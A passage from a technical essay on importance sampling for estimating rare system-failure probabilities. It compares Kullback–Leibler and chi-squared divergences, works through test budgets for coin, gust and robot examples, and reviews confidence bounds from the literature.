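L_A = 9.67 + 8 − 4 × 0 = 17.67 nats,

which corresponds to about 47 million tests. Direct Monte Carlo has a critical sample size of only 15,800. Even 47 million is far too low, because the log-weights of the two groups of failures are about 34 nats apart and L_A lies halfway between them. Under q, a failure on the negative side occurs about once in 1.6 × 10^15 tests. Until then, the estimate settles at half the true risk and looks perfectly stable.

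A low L_A also doesn't guarantee a finite variance. In the one-sided problem, the tester could match the mean and variance of q to those of p_A, which are 4.226 and 0.047. This lowers L_A to 0.38 nats and the critical sample size to about 1.5, but it makes the variance of the estimate infinite. Such a narrow q almost never produces the largest values of x, so their weights grow without limit. Lorek and colleagues prove that keeping the variance of a normal q above half that of p prevents this. Beh and colleagues also find that a small divergence can come with heavy-tailed weights. They conjecture that direct Monte Carlo may converge faster than this closely matched q once there are enough tests for both methods to work.

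### Ninety heads in 100 tosses

Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate their rare-event theorem with coins. The fair coin, which supplied the tests in the previous section's example, is now the nominal distribution p. A failure is 90 or more heads in 100 tosses, and the tests come from a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9.

The failure probability can be counted exactly. There are 2^100, or about 1.27 × 10^30, equally likely sequences of tosses, and about 1.94 × 10^13 of them have at least 90 heads. Dividing gives

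P(A) ≈ 1.53 × 10⁻¹⁷.

The overall divergence is

D(p||q) = 50 log(0.5/0.9) + 50 log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 51.1 nats,

and its exponential is about 1.5 × 10^22. If that were the number of tests needed, importance sampling would be over 200,000 times worse than direct Monte Carlo, whose critical sample size is 6.5 × 10^16.

For the failure-conditioned divergence, the log-weight of a sequence with x heads is

log w(x) = 100 log 0.5 − x log 0.9 − (100 − x) log 0.1.

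Among the failures, the average number of heads under p is 90.12, which makes the average log-weight −37.07. Since log(1/P(A)) is 38.72,

L_A = 38.72 − 37.07 ≈ 1.65 nats,

and the critical sample size is about 5.2.

The biased coin gives 90 or more heads in 58% of tests, so a failure takes 1.7 tests on average. The critical number of failures is about 3 because the biased coin often gives more than 90 heads. Under p, 89% of failures have exactly 90 heads, but q gives exactly 90 in only 13% of tests and more than 90 in 45%. No scaled weight exceeds 6.8, so the number of tests needed cannot be enormous.

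### An error in the published example

Chatterjee and Diaconis give very different numbers for this example, with P(A) at about 0.68 × 10⁻⁴⁵ and the critical sample size at about 1.7 × 10²⁸, which they call "still an impossible sample size". Both the preprint and the 2018 journal version give these figures.

The published value of P(A) is too small to be right. A run of 100 heads is one of the failures, and it alone has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 7.9 × 10⁻³¹.

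The mistake is in the proof of the proposition behind the example, where an approximation is upside down. Let N be the number of tosses, r the share of heads that defines a failure (here 0.9), and

k = r^r · (1 − r)^(1 − r),

which is about 0.72. Stirling's formula, the standard approximation for factorials, gives the number of sequences with exactly rN heads as roughly

k^(−N)/√(2πNr(1 − r)).

For 100 tosses this is 1.75 × 10^13, close to the exact 1.73 × 10^13. The proof has k^N instead of k^(−N), which gives 10⁻¹⁵, but the number of sequences can't be below one. The proof as printed gives a P(A) of 0.90 × 10⁻⁴⁵. Also replacing the full square root with √N gives the published 0.68 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the arithmetic probably contains a second slip.

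The effect on the divergence is dramatic. When the biased coin lands heads with probability r, the main terms of L_A are

L_A ≈ −log(number of failing sequences) − N log k.

With the correct count, the first term is about +N log k, so the two terms cancel except for about ½ log N. With the inverted count, the first term is −N log k, and the two terms add up to −2N log k. For 100 tosses the sum is 65.0 nats, and e^65.0 is the published figure of 1.7 × 10^28.

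According to the published proposition, the critical sample size rises exponentially with the number of tosses, N, but in the corrected calculation it rises only as the square root of N. For 900 or more heads in 1,000 tosses, an event with a probability below 10⁻¹⁶¹, the corrected critical sample size is about 16, while the published formula gives about 10²⁸².

The proposition also states that, for large N, the best biased coin is the one that lands heads with probability r. This part remains true because the number of failing sequences doesn't depend on which coin the tester uses.

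There appears to be no published correction. The error does not affect the rare-event theorem, because its proof uses only the scaled weights and the general theorem, neither of which depends on Stirling's formula. Applied correctly, the theorem supports importance sampling in this example far more strongly than the published numbers do.

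## How many tests does a given error bound require?

The critical sample size is the number of tests at which estimates start to be roughly right. Setting a test budget also requires choosing an error bound. In the example where the system fails for gusts of 4 or more and the tests come from a normal distribution with mean 4, the critical sample size is 4.3, but five tests are too few to certify anything.

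The rare-event theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis does convert the divergence into an error, but at a high price. In the gust example the scaled weight w_A is largest at x = 4, where it equals 10.6. The theorem's probability term therefore vanishes once t exceeds about 1.8, which leaves

average of |Î/P(A) − 1| ≤ e^(−t/4) = (exp(L_A)/n)^(1/4).

For a 5% error, this gives n = 4.3/0.05⁴, or about 690,000 tests, and for a 10% error it gives about 43,000. The relative standard error actually reaches 5% at about 1,800 tests and 10% at about 450.

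The fourth root comes from the cut-off in the proof. The sampling error below a cut-off a is at most √(a/n), and the proof sets a to the geometric mean of exp(L_A) and n, so the cut-off rises as the tester adds tests. A tester who knows that no scaled weight exceeds 10.6 can fix a at 10.6 without cutting off any weights. The bound is then √(10.6/n), which falls to 5% at about 4,200 tests. The theorem can't use this bound because it doesn't assume that the weights have a maximum.

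### The variance formula

The exact standard error depends on a different divergence. Under q the scaled weight w_A has mean 1, so the variance of a single scaled result is

Σ q(x) w_A(x)² − 1 = Σ p_A(x) w_A(x) − 1,

because q · w_A = p_A. The right-hand side is the chi-squared divergence χ²(p_A||q), the average scaled weight under p_A minus one. Averaging n independent tests divides the variance by n:

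(relative standard error)² = χ²(p_A||q)/n.

This holds for every n and needs no concentration condition. For the robot with four equally likely floors, the scaled weight is 3.2 on oil and 0.8 on ice. Its average under p_A is 0.8 × 3.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 2.72, so χ² is 1.72. A 10% standard error therefore requires 172 tests, as before.

In the gust example the average scaled weight is

e^16 · Q(8)/P(A)² ≈ 5.51,

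where Q(8) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 8. Subtracting one gives χ² = 4.51, hence 451 tests for 10% and 1,804 for 5%.

### How chi-squared relates to the Kullback–Leibler divergence

The two divergences average the same weights in different ways. L_A is the average of log w_A under p_A, and χ² + 1 is the average of w_A itself. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average:

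L_A ≤ log(χ² + 1), or exp(L_A) ≤ χ² + 1.

The two sides are equal only if every failure has the same scaled weight. This is true of direct Monte Carlo, where both sides equal 1/P(A).

Combined with the variance formula, the inequality gives a minimum budget. A relative standard error of ε takes at least

(exp(L_A) − 1)/ε²

tests, which is the rare-event form of a bound by Sanz-Alonso. For the gusts and a 10% error the minimum is 330, not far below the true 451. The inequality also shows how bad the estimate still is at the critical sample size. With n = exp(L_A), the relative standard error is at least √(1 − exp(−L_A)), which is close to 100% for any sizeable L_A.

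L_A gives no upper bound on χ², which can be far larger than exp(L_A). The table lists both quantities for the examples in the earlier sections.

| Example | Critical sample size | Chi-squared | Tests for 10% | Direct Monte Carlo for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, equal floors | 2.4 | 1.72 | 172 | 9,900 |
| Robot, little oil | 175 | 639 | 63,900 | 9,900 |
| Gusts of 4 or more, q with mean 4 | 4.3 | 4.51 | 451 | 3.2 million |
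| Gusts of 4 or more, q with mean 8 | 5,200 | 11,000 | 1.1 million | 3.2 million |
| Gusts beyond 4 in either direction, q with mean 4 | 47 million | 1.1 × 10^15 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 1.6 million |
| At least 90 heads, biased coin | 5.2 | 5.1 | 510 | 6.5 × 10^18 |

When the importance distribution suits the failures, the two figures nearly agree. Li and colleagues prove that this is typical when q is a normal distribution centred on the most likely failure. If the boundary of the failure set is flat, the ratio of exp(L_A) to χ² tends to 2/e, or about 0.74, as the failure becomes rarer. For some boundaries that curve away from q's centre, however, χ² can be infinite while L_A remains moderate.

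The chi-squared divergence can reveal the neglected group of failures in the two-sided gust example, because it averages the weights rather than their logarithms, and that group's weights dominate the average. But a tester who doesn't know the group exists will leave it out of both the chi-squared and KL calculations.

Chi-squared can also ask for too much, as it did for the 100 coin tosses.

### When the variance is infinite

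The variance formula fails altogether for the earlier pair of normal distributions with mean 0, where p has variance 1 and q has variance 1/2. Li and colleagues apply this pair to a rare failure. The weight is

w(x) = e^(x²/2)/√2,

and p(x)²/q(x) is 0.282 for every x. The average squared weight is the integral of this constant over the failure set. If the system fails whenever x is at least z, the integral runs from z to infinity and the variance is infinite for every z.

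This q has exactly half the variance of p, the limit that Lorek and colleagues gave. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) gives a closed formula for the chi-squared divergence between normal distributions, and the divergence becomes infinite at this limit.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, by contrast, is finite:

L_A = log(1/P(A)) − ½ log 2 + ½ · (average of x² under p_A).

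For z = 4 this comes to 18.96 nats, and the critical sample size is about 170 million, compared with 31,600 for direct Monte Carlo. This q does much worse because it puts less probability than p on large x, where all the failures are.

The same q causes little error when a tester estimates the constant 1. The variance is still infinite, but the overall divergence is only 0.15 nats. Among weights up to 10,000, the variance is about 1.5, and conditions with larger weights have only about 0.001% of the probability under p. By the cut-off argument, the average error after 10,000 tests is therefore at most about 1.2%.

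The variance is infinite in both problems, so the standard error is infinite however many tests are run, and any error bar based on a standard error is meaningless. The divergence distinguishes the two problems, since it puts the critical sample size at about 1 in one and 170 million in the other. Neither the variance nor the divergence gives the number of tests needed for a given error bound. For the failure at z = 4, the cut-off argument guarantees an average relative error of 10% only after about 40 billion tests.

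### Minimum sizes from other divergences

Sanz-Alonso's lower limit on the number of tests, described earlier for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, extends to a whole family of divergences. For chi-squared, the largest divergence that the weights of n tests can show is n − 1 instead of log n. With both tolerances at 0.1, n then has to be at least

(χ² + 1.1)/1.21.

The guarantee has the same form as before, but with the average weight under p instead of the average log-weight. That average equals one plus the chi-squared divergence, not the risk, so an error in it may not matter to the tester. In the coin example, the minimum number of tests is about 2.3 million, yet most campaigns of one million tests already gave estimates averaging 0.89.

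Sanz-Alonso also derives limits for the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event, and for the related Hellinger distance. Both distances have a maximum, so the limits do too. With the same tolerances, the limit never exceeds about 7 tests for total variation and 110 for Hellinger, however different the distributions are. For direct Monte Carlo with a risk of 1 in 100,000, the total variation limit is still about 7 tests, although the tester needs at least 100,000 to expect one failure.

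One figure in that paper shows the danger of estimating chi-squared by simulation. The distribution of interest is normal with mean 3.5, the samples come from a normal distribution with mean 0, and both have variance 1. Sanz-Alonso estimated chi-squared from 10^8 samples and reported a minimum sample size of about 10^4. The closed formula that he and Wang later published gives χ² + 1 = e^12.25, or about 209,000, which makes the minimum about 173,000. The average squared weight comes mostly from values near 7, but a standard normal variable exceeds 7 only about once in 780 billion draws, so the 10^8 samples almost certainly contained no values that large.

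### Is chi-squared the real threshold?

Sanz-Alonso and Wang argue that the sample size has to grow with ρ = χ² + 1. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a threshold that can be much smaller, the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The two results do not contradict each other because they concern different conditions.

Sanz-Alonso and Wang show that an estimate that divides by the sum of the weights has a mean squared error of at most 4ρ/n for every quantity with values between −1 and 1. Their converse assumes a sequence of problems in which ρ grows without limit and the variance of the weight under p, divided by ρ², stays below some constant smaller than 1. Then, for any δ > 0, n = ρ^(1+δ) tests are enough, but with n = ρ^(1−δ) tests the estimate of some bounded quantity will be badly wrong with a probability that approaches 1.

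Under this assumption, a good share of p's probability falls on conditions whose weights are comparable to ρ, which rules out cases where a few extreme weights inflate chi-squared. The example of 100 coin tosses violates the assumption badly, because the variance of the weight under p is about 14,000 times ρ². Sanz-Alonso and Wang acknowledge that the assumption may fail in high dimensions.

They also ran an experiment with five unknown numbers and five noisy measurements of them. The samples came from the prior distribution of the unknowns, and the target was their posterior distribution given the measurements. Chi-squared grows as γ⁻⁵ as the noise size γ shrinks. In 400 repetitions per setting, as the noise shrank, one weight dominated the rest more often when n grew as γ⁻⁴ and less often when n grew as γ⁻⁶. The results fit their theory, but they can't be used to choose between the two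 thresholds, because exp(L) also grows as γ⁻⁵ in this problem.

Their bound also limits only the absolute error, so it too is of little use for a rare failure. In the gust example, the chi-squared divergence between the full distributions p and q gives ρ = e^16, or about 8.9 million. Bringing 4ρ/n down to the square of a tenth of the risk would take 3.5 × 10^18 tests, whereas the variance formula with p_A gives 451.

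### Matching upper and lower limits

Block and Shetty replace the divergence with a quantity that describes the weights in more detail. In their setting, Z is an unknown normalizing constant, samples come from q, and a computable ratio λ(x) equals Z times the density of the distribution of interest divided by q. A failure probability fits this setting exactly, with p_A as the distribution of interest, the weighted result f(x)w(x) as λ(x), and P(A) as Z.

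For any M > 0, let

G(M) = ∫₀^M Pr_A(w_A ≥ t) dt.

They call this the integrated coverage. It equals the average under p_A of the smaller of w_A and M. Their upper limit, in the notation used here, is as follows.

*Let the n tests be independent draws from q, let ε and δ lie between 0 and 1, and let M satisfy G(M)/M ≤ ε/4. Then there is a constant C, the same for all problems, and an estimate that lies between (1 − ε)P(A) and (1 + ε)P(A) with probability at least 1 − δ whenever*

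n ≥ C · M · log(1/δ)/ε.

A suitable M exists for every ε as long as q is positive wherever p_A is. The theorem doesn't require finite variance or concentration. The estimate is the median of group averages described earlier, with about 8 log(1/δ) groups.

The lower limit applies to any q that gives no single condition a positive probability, and to any ε up to 1/2. For every such q, there is a family of distributions of interest for which any method needs at least about M/ε tests to come within ε with probability 2/3, where M now satisfies G(M)/M ≤ ε. The two limits therefore agree up to constants. But the lower limit is a worst case over the family, so a particular system may need fewer tests.

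If chi-squared is finite, G(M) never exceeds χ² + 1, and the theorem gives a budget of order (χ² + 1)/ε², in line with the variance formula. The theorem improves on that formula when chi-squared is infinite. For the constant 1 in the example with variances 1 and 1/2, an error of 10% needs an M of only about 76, so the budget is of order 760 · log(1/δ). This is not an exact number of tests because C is unspecified.

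A second theorem starts from a divergence instead of G. A convex function f ≥ 0 with f(1) = f′(1) = 0 defines the divergence D_f, the average of f(w_A) under q. Suppose f(t)/t² never increases once t is above some c ≥ 1, and let γ(M) be the smallest t ≥ 1 with f(t)/t ≥ M. Then the same guarantee holds if n is at least a constant times the larger of

γ(6D_f/ε) · log(1/δ)/ε and c²/ε².

For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, f(t) = t log t − t + 1, and the condition holds from t ≈ 4.9 onwards. Because γ grows exponentially in this case, the test budget is of order exp(c′L_A/ε)/ε, where c′ is a constant. This is the budget given earlier for a tester who knows only the divergence.

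Knowing a measure intermediate in strength between the two divergences gives a budget between these extremes. For example, if the tester knows only that the average of √w_A under p_A is D, the theorem gives a budget of order D²/ε³. Total variation and Hellinger distance can't guarantee any finite budget, because q can miss some failures entirely even when either distance is small.

### Bounds that hold with a stated confidence

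A standard error describes the typical size of the error. A certificate needs a statement such as "with 95% confidence, the risk is below this value". Chebyshev's inequality gives one from chi-squared alone. The estimate is within ε of the truth, in relative terms, with probability at least 1 − δ if

n ≥ χ²/(δε²).

For the gusts, estimating the failure risk to within 10% of its true value takes about 9,000 tests at 95% confidence and about 45,000 at 99%. If the estimate is close to normally distributed, 1,730 tests are enough for 95%, but that confidence level is only approximate.

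Hoeffding's inequality uses the largest possible result instead of the variance. If every weighted result lies between 0 and B, then with probability at least 1 − β

P(A) ≤ Î + B · √(log(1/β)/(2n)).

In the gust example, B is e⁻⁸, or 10.6 times the risk. For the added margin to be 10% of the risk at 95% confidence, n must be about 16,800. The inequality allows for results that are often as large as B, but in this example they aren't.

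An empirical Bernstein bound takes the observed variance V into account. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, adapt one to weighted tests:

P(A) ≤ Î + √(2V log(2/β)/n) + 7B log(2/β)/(3(n − 1)),

again with probability at least 1 − β. (The printed theorem extends the root sign over both terms, but the proof has this form.) If V is close to the true variance, the gusts now need about 5,000 tests for the same margin.

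Both bounds require B, and the tester can set B = e⁻⁸ only by knowing that the system never fails below 4. Without that knowledge, the tester has to allow for failures at any x, and the weight exp(8 − 4x) grows without limit as x decreases. Dietrich and colleagues solve this by drawing a share α of the tests from a distribution aimed at suspected failures and the rest from p, so that the weight never exceeds 1/(1 − α).

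For a rare failure, this protection greatly increases the number of tests needed. With α = 0.5 the cap is 2, which is about 63,000 times the risk in the gust example. The Bernstein bound then requires about 5.6 million tests and the Hoeffding bound about 600 billion. Direct Monte Carlo would need roughly 8.5 million for a similar margin, so importance sampling loses nearly all its benefit. Choosing a better aimed distribution can't restore that benefit, because the cap is always at least 1, and even with a cap of 1 the last term of the Bernstein bound alone requires about 8.6/(εP(A)) tests at 95% confidence, or 2.7 million here.

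Some of those tests are needed because the tester may not know every way the system can fail. Suppose failures under conditions that nobody suspects add 10% to the risk. To rule this out with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 3/(0.1 × P(A)), or 950,000, tests drawn from p without finding such a failure. Using only 5,000 tests is therefore justified only if the tester already knows where the system can fail.

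Dietrich and colleagues tried their bound on failures that were not very rare. For a simulated quadrotor with a failure probability of about 0.0137, a million tests with α = 0.15 gave an upper bound of 0.0138. A standard binomial bound from a million direct tests gave 0.0143. Both bounds had a confidence level of 99.9999%.

In a cruise-control simulation with a failure probability of 0.00845, the gap between the paper's bound and the true value shrank almost in proportion to 1/n, compared with about 1/√n for the binomial bound. This faster rate lasts only while the term with B is larger than the square-root term. Unless the variance is exactly zero, the square-root term eventually becomes larger as n grows.

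If the weights have no known upper limit, the tester can clip them. *PACK* (2026), a method for protein design, replaces every scaled weight above a threshold with the threshold and applies an empirical Bernstein bound to the clipped average. It separately bounds the probability that a scaled weight exceeds the threshold. The chance that the combined interval is wrong is at most the sum of the chances that each bound is wrong. Clipping can only lower the average, so the clipped results alone support a lower bound on the risk. The upper bound that a safety case needs also requires the bound on the probability of exceeding the threshold.

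All these bounds assume that the tester fixes n in advance. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that the bounds no longer hold if the tester watches the estimate and stops when it seems to settle. A tester who wants to stop this way can use versions of the empirical Bernstein bound that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously, provided the weights have a known maximum.

The last table lists the number of tests needed for an error or margin of 10% in the example of gusts of 4 or more, with q centred at 4. W is the largest scaled weight, B/P(A), and any confidence level is 95%.

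| What the tester knows | What the budget guarantees | Required n | Gust example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_A only | Nothing; a smaller n can't reach a standard error of ε | (exp(L_A) − 1)/ε² | 330 |
| L_A only | Error below ε with fixed probability, using the median of group averages | of order exp(c′L_A/ε)/ε | constants unspecified |
| L_A, and that log w_A never exceeds L_A + t/2 | Average error below ε | exp(L_A)/ε⁴ | 43,000 |
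| χ² | Standard error of ε | χ²/ε² | 451 |
| χ² | Error below ε with confidence 1 − δ | χ²/(δε²) | 9,000 |
| W | Upper bound with margin ε (Hoeffding) | W² log(1/β)/(2ε²) | 16,800 |
| W and the observed variance | Upper bound with margin ε (empirical Bernstein) | from the formula above | 5,000 |
| Only that half the tests come from p | Upper bound with margin ε (empirical Bernstein) | at least 7 log(2/β)/(3εP(A)) | 5.6 million |

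## When is the divergence easy to compute?

The overall divergence D(p||q) compares two distributions, and a tester who has a formula for each can calculate it before running the system at all. The failure-conditioned divergence also depends on the system. Since p_A(x) = p(x)/P(A) for every failure,

L_A = log(1/P(A)) + average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over failures drawn from p.

The tests are supposed to measure the risk P(A), and computing the average requires knowing which conditions cause failures and how likely each one is. Chatterjee and Diaconis concede that their theory may therefore be of little practical use. People turn to importance sampling because they understand the distribution of interest poorly, so asking them for its divergence from q seems pointless. In system testing, this objection applies mainly to p_A, because the tester has usually written down p.

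Comparing two importance distributions is easier than calculating L_A for either, because the term log(1/P(A)) is the same for both and cancels, leaving only the averages to compare.

### Finite lists of conditions

For a finite list, D(p||q) is a sum with one term per condition, as it was for the robot's four floors. In practice the entries are often classes of conditions. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, builds such a list for automatic trains by dividing weather, track and signals into classes and giving the combinations probabilities. Suppose p and q differ only in the class probabilities p_i and q_i, and the system fails in a share r_i of class i. Then P(A) = Σ p_i r_i and

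L_A = log(1/P(A)) + Σ (p_i r_i/P(A)) · log(p_i/q_i).

Wiesbrock's introductory example is a program that classifies photographs as dogs or cats and mislabels 15% of dogs and 5% of cats. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so P(A) is 9.3%. One imaginary tester uses 100 dogs and 900 cats, and another uses 900 dogs and 100 cats. The table also includes p itself and the best possible mix of the two classes.

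| Dogs in the tests | Overall divergence | Failure-conditioned divergence | Critical sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 | 3.24 | 25.6 |
| 43% (p itself) | 0 | 2.38 | 10.8 |
| 69% (best mix) | 0.15 | 2.24 | 9.3 |
| 90% | 0.68 | 2.40 | 11.0 |

A test mix with 10% dogs is better than one with 90% by the overall divergence, but worse by the failure-conditioned divergence, because nine of every thirteen errors are on dogs. Even the best mix saves few tests, since errors within each class remain as rare as before. Finer classes would help if they separated hard photographs from easy ones. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing the classes until the failure rate is roughly uniform within each one.

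Such lists soon become too long to add up term by term. Twenty attributes with five classes each have about 95 trillion combinations.

### Closed formulas

For several common distributions, the overall divergence has a short formula.

| Distribution | Under p | Under q | Overall divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | heads with probability a | heads with probability b | a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)) |
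| Poisson count | mean a | mean b | a log(a/b) − a + b |
| Exponential waiting time | mean a | mean b | log(b/a) + a/b − 1 |
| Normal | mean m, standard deviation s | mean m′, standard deviation s′ | log(s′/s) + (s² + (m − m′)²)/(2s′²) − ½ |

For d parameters that are jointly normal, with mean vectors m and m′ and covariance matrices S and S′, the formula becomes

D(p||q) = ½ [ tr(S′⁻¹S) − d + log(det S′/det S) + (m − m′)ᵀ S′⁻¹ (m − m′) ],

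where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and det is its determinant.

Beh, Shadmi and Simatos (2023), in *Insight from the Kullback–Leibler divergence into adaptive importance sampling schemes*, derive the corresponding formula for the failure-conditioned divergence. With one parameter, p standard normal and q normal with mean m and standard deviation s, it reads

L_A = log(1/P(A)) + log s + (v + (μ − m)²)/(2s²) − (v + μ²)/2,

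where μ and v are the mean and variance of the failures under p. For gusts of 4 or more, these are 4.226 and 0.047, and with m = 4 and s = 1 the formula returns the earlier 1.46 nats. Nothing else about the shape of the failure set matters. The same is true in d dimensions, though a tester with 50 parameters needs 50 means and 1,275 variances and covariances, as well as P(A).

The normal case also covers many other distributions, because they are transformations of a normal one and a one-to-one change of coordinates leaves the divergence unchanged.

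Chatterjee and Diaconis give a formula for a whole class of distributions, the one-parameter exponential families. Here the probability of x is proportional to exp(−βH(x)), where H is a fixed function and β is a number that the tester can vary. Let F(β) be the logarithm of the sum of exp(−βH(x)) over all x. If p has parameter β and q has parameter β₀, then

D(p||q) = F(β₀) − F(β) − (β₀ − β) F′(β),

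and the log-weight has standard deviation σ = |β₀ − β| √F″(β) under p. One function and its derivatives therefore give both the threshold and its spread. For 100 tosses with p at 0.7 and q at 0.5, they return the earlier 8.23 and 3.88 nats. (The paper's own example of independent two-valued variables prints σ with an extra factor of 4, which does not follow from its definition.) The theorem's error bound for n = exp(L + rσ) is again loose. It contains the term 4/r, which falls to 10% only at r = 40, and in the coin example that is 155 nats above L.

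For failures, the tester needs P(A) and the average of H over the failures:

L_A = log(1/P(A)) + F(β₀) − F(β) − (β − β₀) · (average of H over failures).

This is why the average number of heads, 90.12, was enough to calculate L_A for 90 or more heads in 100 tosses.

### Independent parameters and step-by-step processes

If the parameters are independent under both p and q, the log-weight is a sum of one term per parameter, and so is D(p||q). For 20 parameters with five values each, this replaces a sum over 95 trillion combinations with 20 sums of five terms.

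The parameters are often independent under q but not under p, because conditions such as storms and lightning occur together in reality but are simpler for a tester to draw separately. The lecture notes *Kullback-Leibler Divergence* show that the joint divergence is then at least the sum of the parameters' separate divergences, with equality only if p is independent too. For example, two standard normal parameters with a correlation of 0.9 under p and none under q have separate divergences of zero, but their joint divergence is −½ log(1 − 0.81) = 0.83 nats. Ten such pairs add 8.3 nats, and exp(8.3) is about 4,000.

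Many tests unfold in steps, with each step depending on what came before. The chain rule then gives

The divergence D(p||q) is a sum with one term for each step. The term for step t is the divergence between p's and q's distributions for that step given the past, averaged over pasts drawn from p.

Notes on MIT OpenCourseWare call each of these averages, taken over pasts drawn from p, a conditional divergence. Suppose a simulated drive lasts 600 seconds, and in each second a pedestrian steps out with probability 0.001 under p and 0.01 under q. Each second adds 0.0067 nats to the divergence, for a total of 4.0. If q raises the probability only near crossings, where the car spends 5% of its time whatever the pedestrians do, the total is 0.2 nats. A language model that writes its answer token by token is also a process of this kind.

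For the failure-conditioned divergence, the tester sums the log-ratios along each run that ends in failure, averages these sums under p_A and adds log(1/P(A)). The result is no longer a sum of separate divergences, one for each parameter, because conditioning on failure makes independent parameters dependent. If a car crashes only when the road is wet and the driver ahead brakes hard, those two conditions always occur together among the crashes.

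### The cost of parameters that don't matter

One kind of parameter does separate. Suppose failure depends only on x, and another parameter y is independent of x under both p and q. Among failures, y still has its nominal distribution, so

L_A = (failure-conditioned divergence for x alone) + D(p_y||q_y),

where p_y and q_y are the two distributions of y. Any distortion of y therefore costs its full overall divergence and brings no extra failures in return.

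The individual costs are small but they add up. Widening a normal parameter from a standard deviation of 1 to 1.5 costs

log 1.5 + 1/(2 × 1.5²) − ½ = 0.128 nats.

Widening 50 irrelevant parameters in this way adds 6.4 nats to the divergence and multiplies the critical sample size by about 590, from 4.3 to about 2,500 in the gust example. The effect on the standard error is worse, because each widened parameter multiplies χ² + 1 by 1.20. Over 50 parameters, this raises χ² from 4.51 to about 56,000. A relative standard error of 10% then requires 5.6 million tests, compared with 3.2 million for direct Monte Carlo.

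Narrowing the test distribution increases the divergence more than widening it does. Reducing the standard deviation by the same factor, to 0.67, adds 0.22 nats per parameter, or 11 nats for 50 parameters. It also makes the variance of the estimate infinite, because 0.67² is less than half the nominal variance.

The same effect helps explain why Owen's first attempt at the software project went badly. If task durations are exponentially distributed, quadrupling a task's average duration produces a divergence of log 4 + ¼ − 1 = 0.64 nats. Six of the ten tasks were off the critical path. If they had no influence on overruns, lengthening them would have added 3.8 nats to the divergence and multiplied the critical sample size by 45.

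A tester who knows that a parameter is irrelevant can draw it from p, so that it adds nothing to the divergence. This is harder when q is fitted to data, because estimation errors slightly distort the distribution of every parameter. The 2023 paper by Beh and colleagues examines a normal q whose means and covariances come from a sample of size m. For a simplified version in which the sample is also normal, they prove that the expected overall divergence grows without limit if m is much smaller than d². For 50 independent standard normal parameters, fitting q to 1,000 draws from p adds about 0.7 nats on average, which doubles exp(L). Fitting it to 100 draws adds about 19 nats, which multiplies exp(L) by more than 100 million.

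### Estimating the overall divergence by sampling

If the divergence has no closed formula, a tester can estimate it by drawing conditions from p and averaging log(p(x)/q(x)) over them. This takes little computation because it doesn't require running the system. If log(p(x)/q(x)) has standard deviation s under p, the average of m draws has standard error s/√m.

If p is 100 tosses of a fair coin and q is 100 tosses of a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads, the log-weight changes by log 9, or 2.2 nats, each time a head replaces a tail. The number of heads under p has a standard deviation of 5, so the standard deviation of the log-weight, s, is 11.0. The average log-weight over 1,000 draws from p is 51.1 nats, with a standard error of 0.35. A thousand draws are therefore enough to estimate exp(L), about 10^22, to within a factor of about 1.4. The same draws also give an estimate of s, which shows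 how sharp the threshold is.

The same draws can't usefully estimate the chi-squared divergence, for the same reason that spoiled Sanz-Alonso's simulation. The average weight comes mostly from results with about 10 heads, and a fair coin gives 10 or fewer heads only once in 6.5 × 10^16 draws.

The draws must come from p, because averaging log(q/p) over tests drawn from q gives the reversed divergence, D(q||p). Wexler and Geiger (2007), in *Importance Sampling via Variational Optimization*, use this direction to estimate the probability of observed evidence in a Bayesian network, a model of the dependencies among many variables. They recommend the Kullback–Leibler divergence partly because such an average converges quickly. The reversed divergence doesn't help with a rare failure, because D(q||p_A) is infinite whenever q gives any safe condition a positive probability.

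### When a density is missing

A second difficulty for Wexler and Geiger is that they can calculate the joint probability of the evidence and any setting of the other variables, but not the probability of the evidence itself, which they would have to divide by to get the conditional distribution. They therefore know the divergence only up to an added constant, the logarithm of the probability they want to estimate. The constant cancels when they compare two importance distributions, but they cannot calculate exp(D) without it.

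The distribution p_A has this problem because P(A) is unknown. Lorek and colleagues mention that Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through the conditions in small random steps, can sometimes draw from p_A even when P(A) is unknown. Those draws give the average of log(p/q) over failures, but the divergence also includes log(1/P(A)), which is still unknown.

A traffic simulator may generate scenes through thousands of lines of code, without any formula for the probability of a given scene. A tester then cannot compute the divergence or the importance weights, and so cannot use importance sampling on the scenes directly. The tester can instead bias the random numbers that feed the simulator, because their distributions are known. The number of tests then depends on the divergence between the real and biased distributions of these random numbers, which is at least as large as the divergence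 between the resulting distributions of scenes.

Another option is to sort samples into bins and compare the histograms, but the result depends on how empty bins are handled. If p gives a bin positive probability and no sample from q lands in it, the estimated divergence is infinite, and any fix requires choosing an arbitrary number.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, compared 1.97 million rows of simulated aircraft encounters with target distributions, one parameter at a time, and gave each empty bin a probability of 10⁻⁶. For the relative heading of the two aircraft, the target was uniform over 100 bins and 4.7% of the bins were empty. Each empty bin adds 0.01 × log(0.01/10⁻⁶) = 0.092 nats, so together they account for about 0.43 of the reported divergence of 1.16 nats. With a floor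 of 10⁻¹², the divergence would have been about 1.81 nats.

Empty bins do not explain every high value in that study. Stefani and colleagues say that empty bins inflated the divergence for the bearing angle, which was 1.12 nats. But only 0.6% of the bins for that angle were empty, and they account for about 0.05 nats, so nearly all of the divergence comes from bins that contained data.

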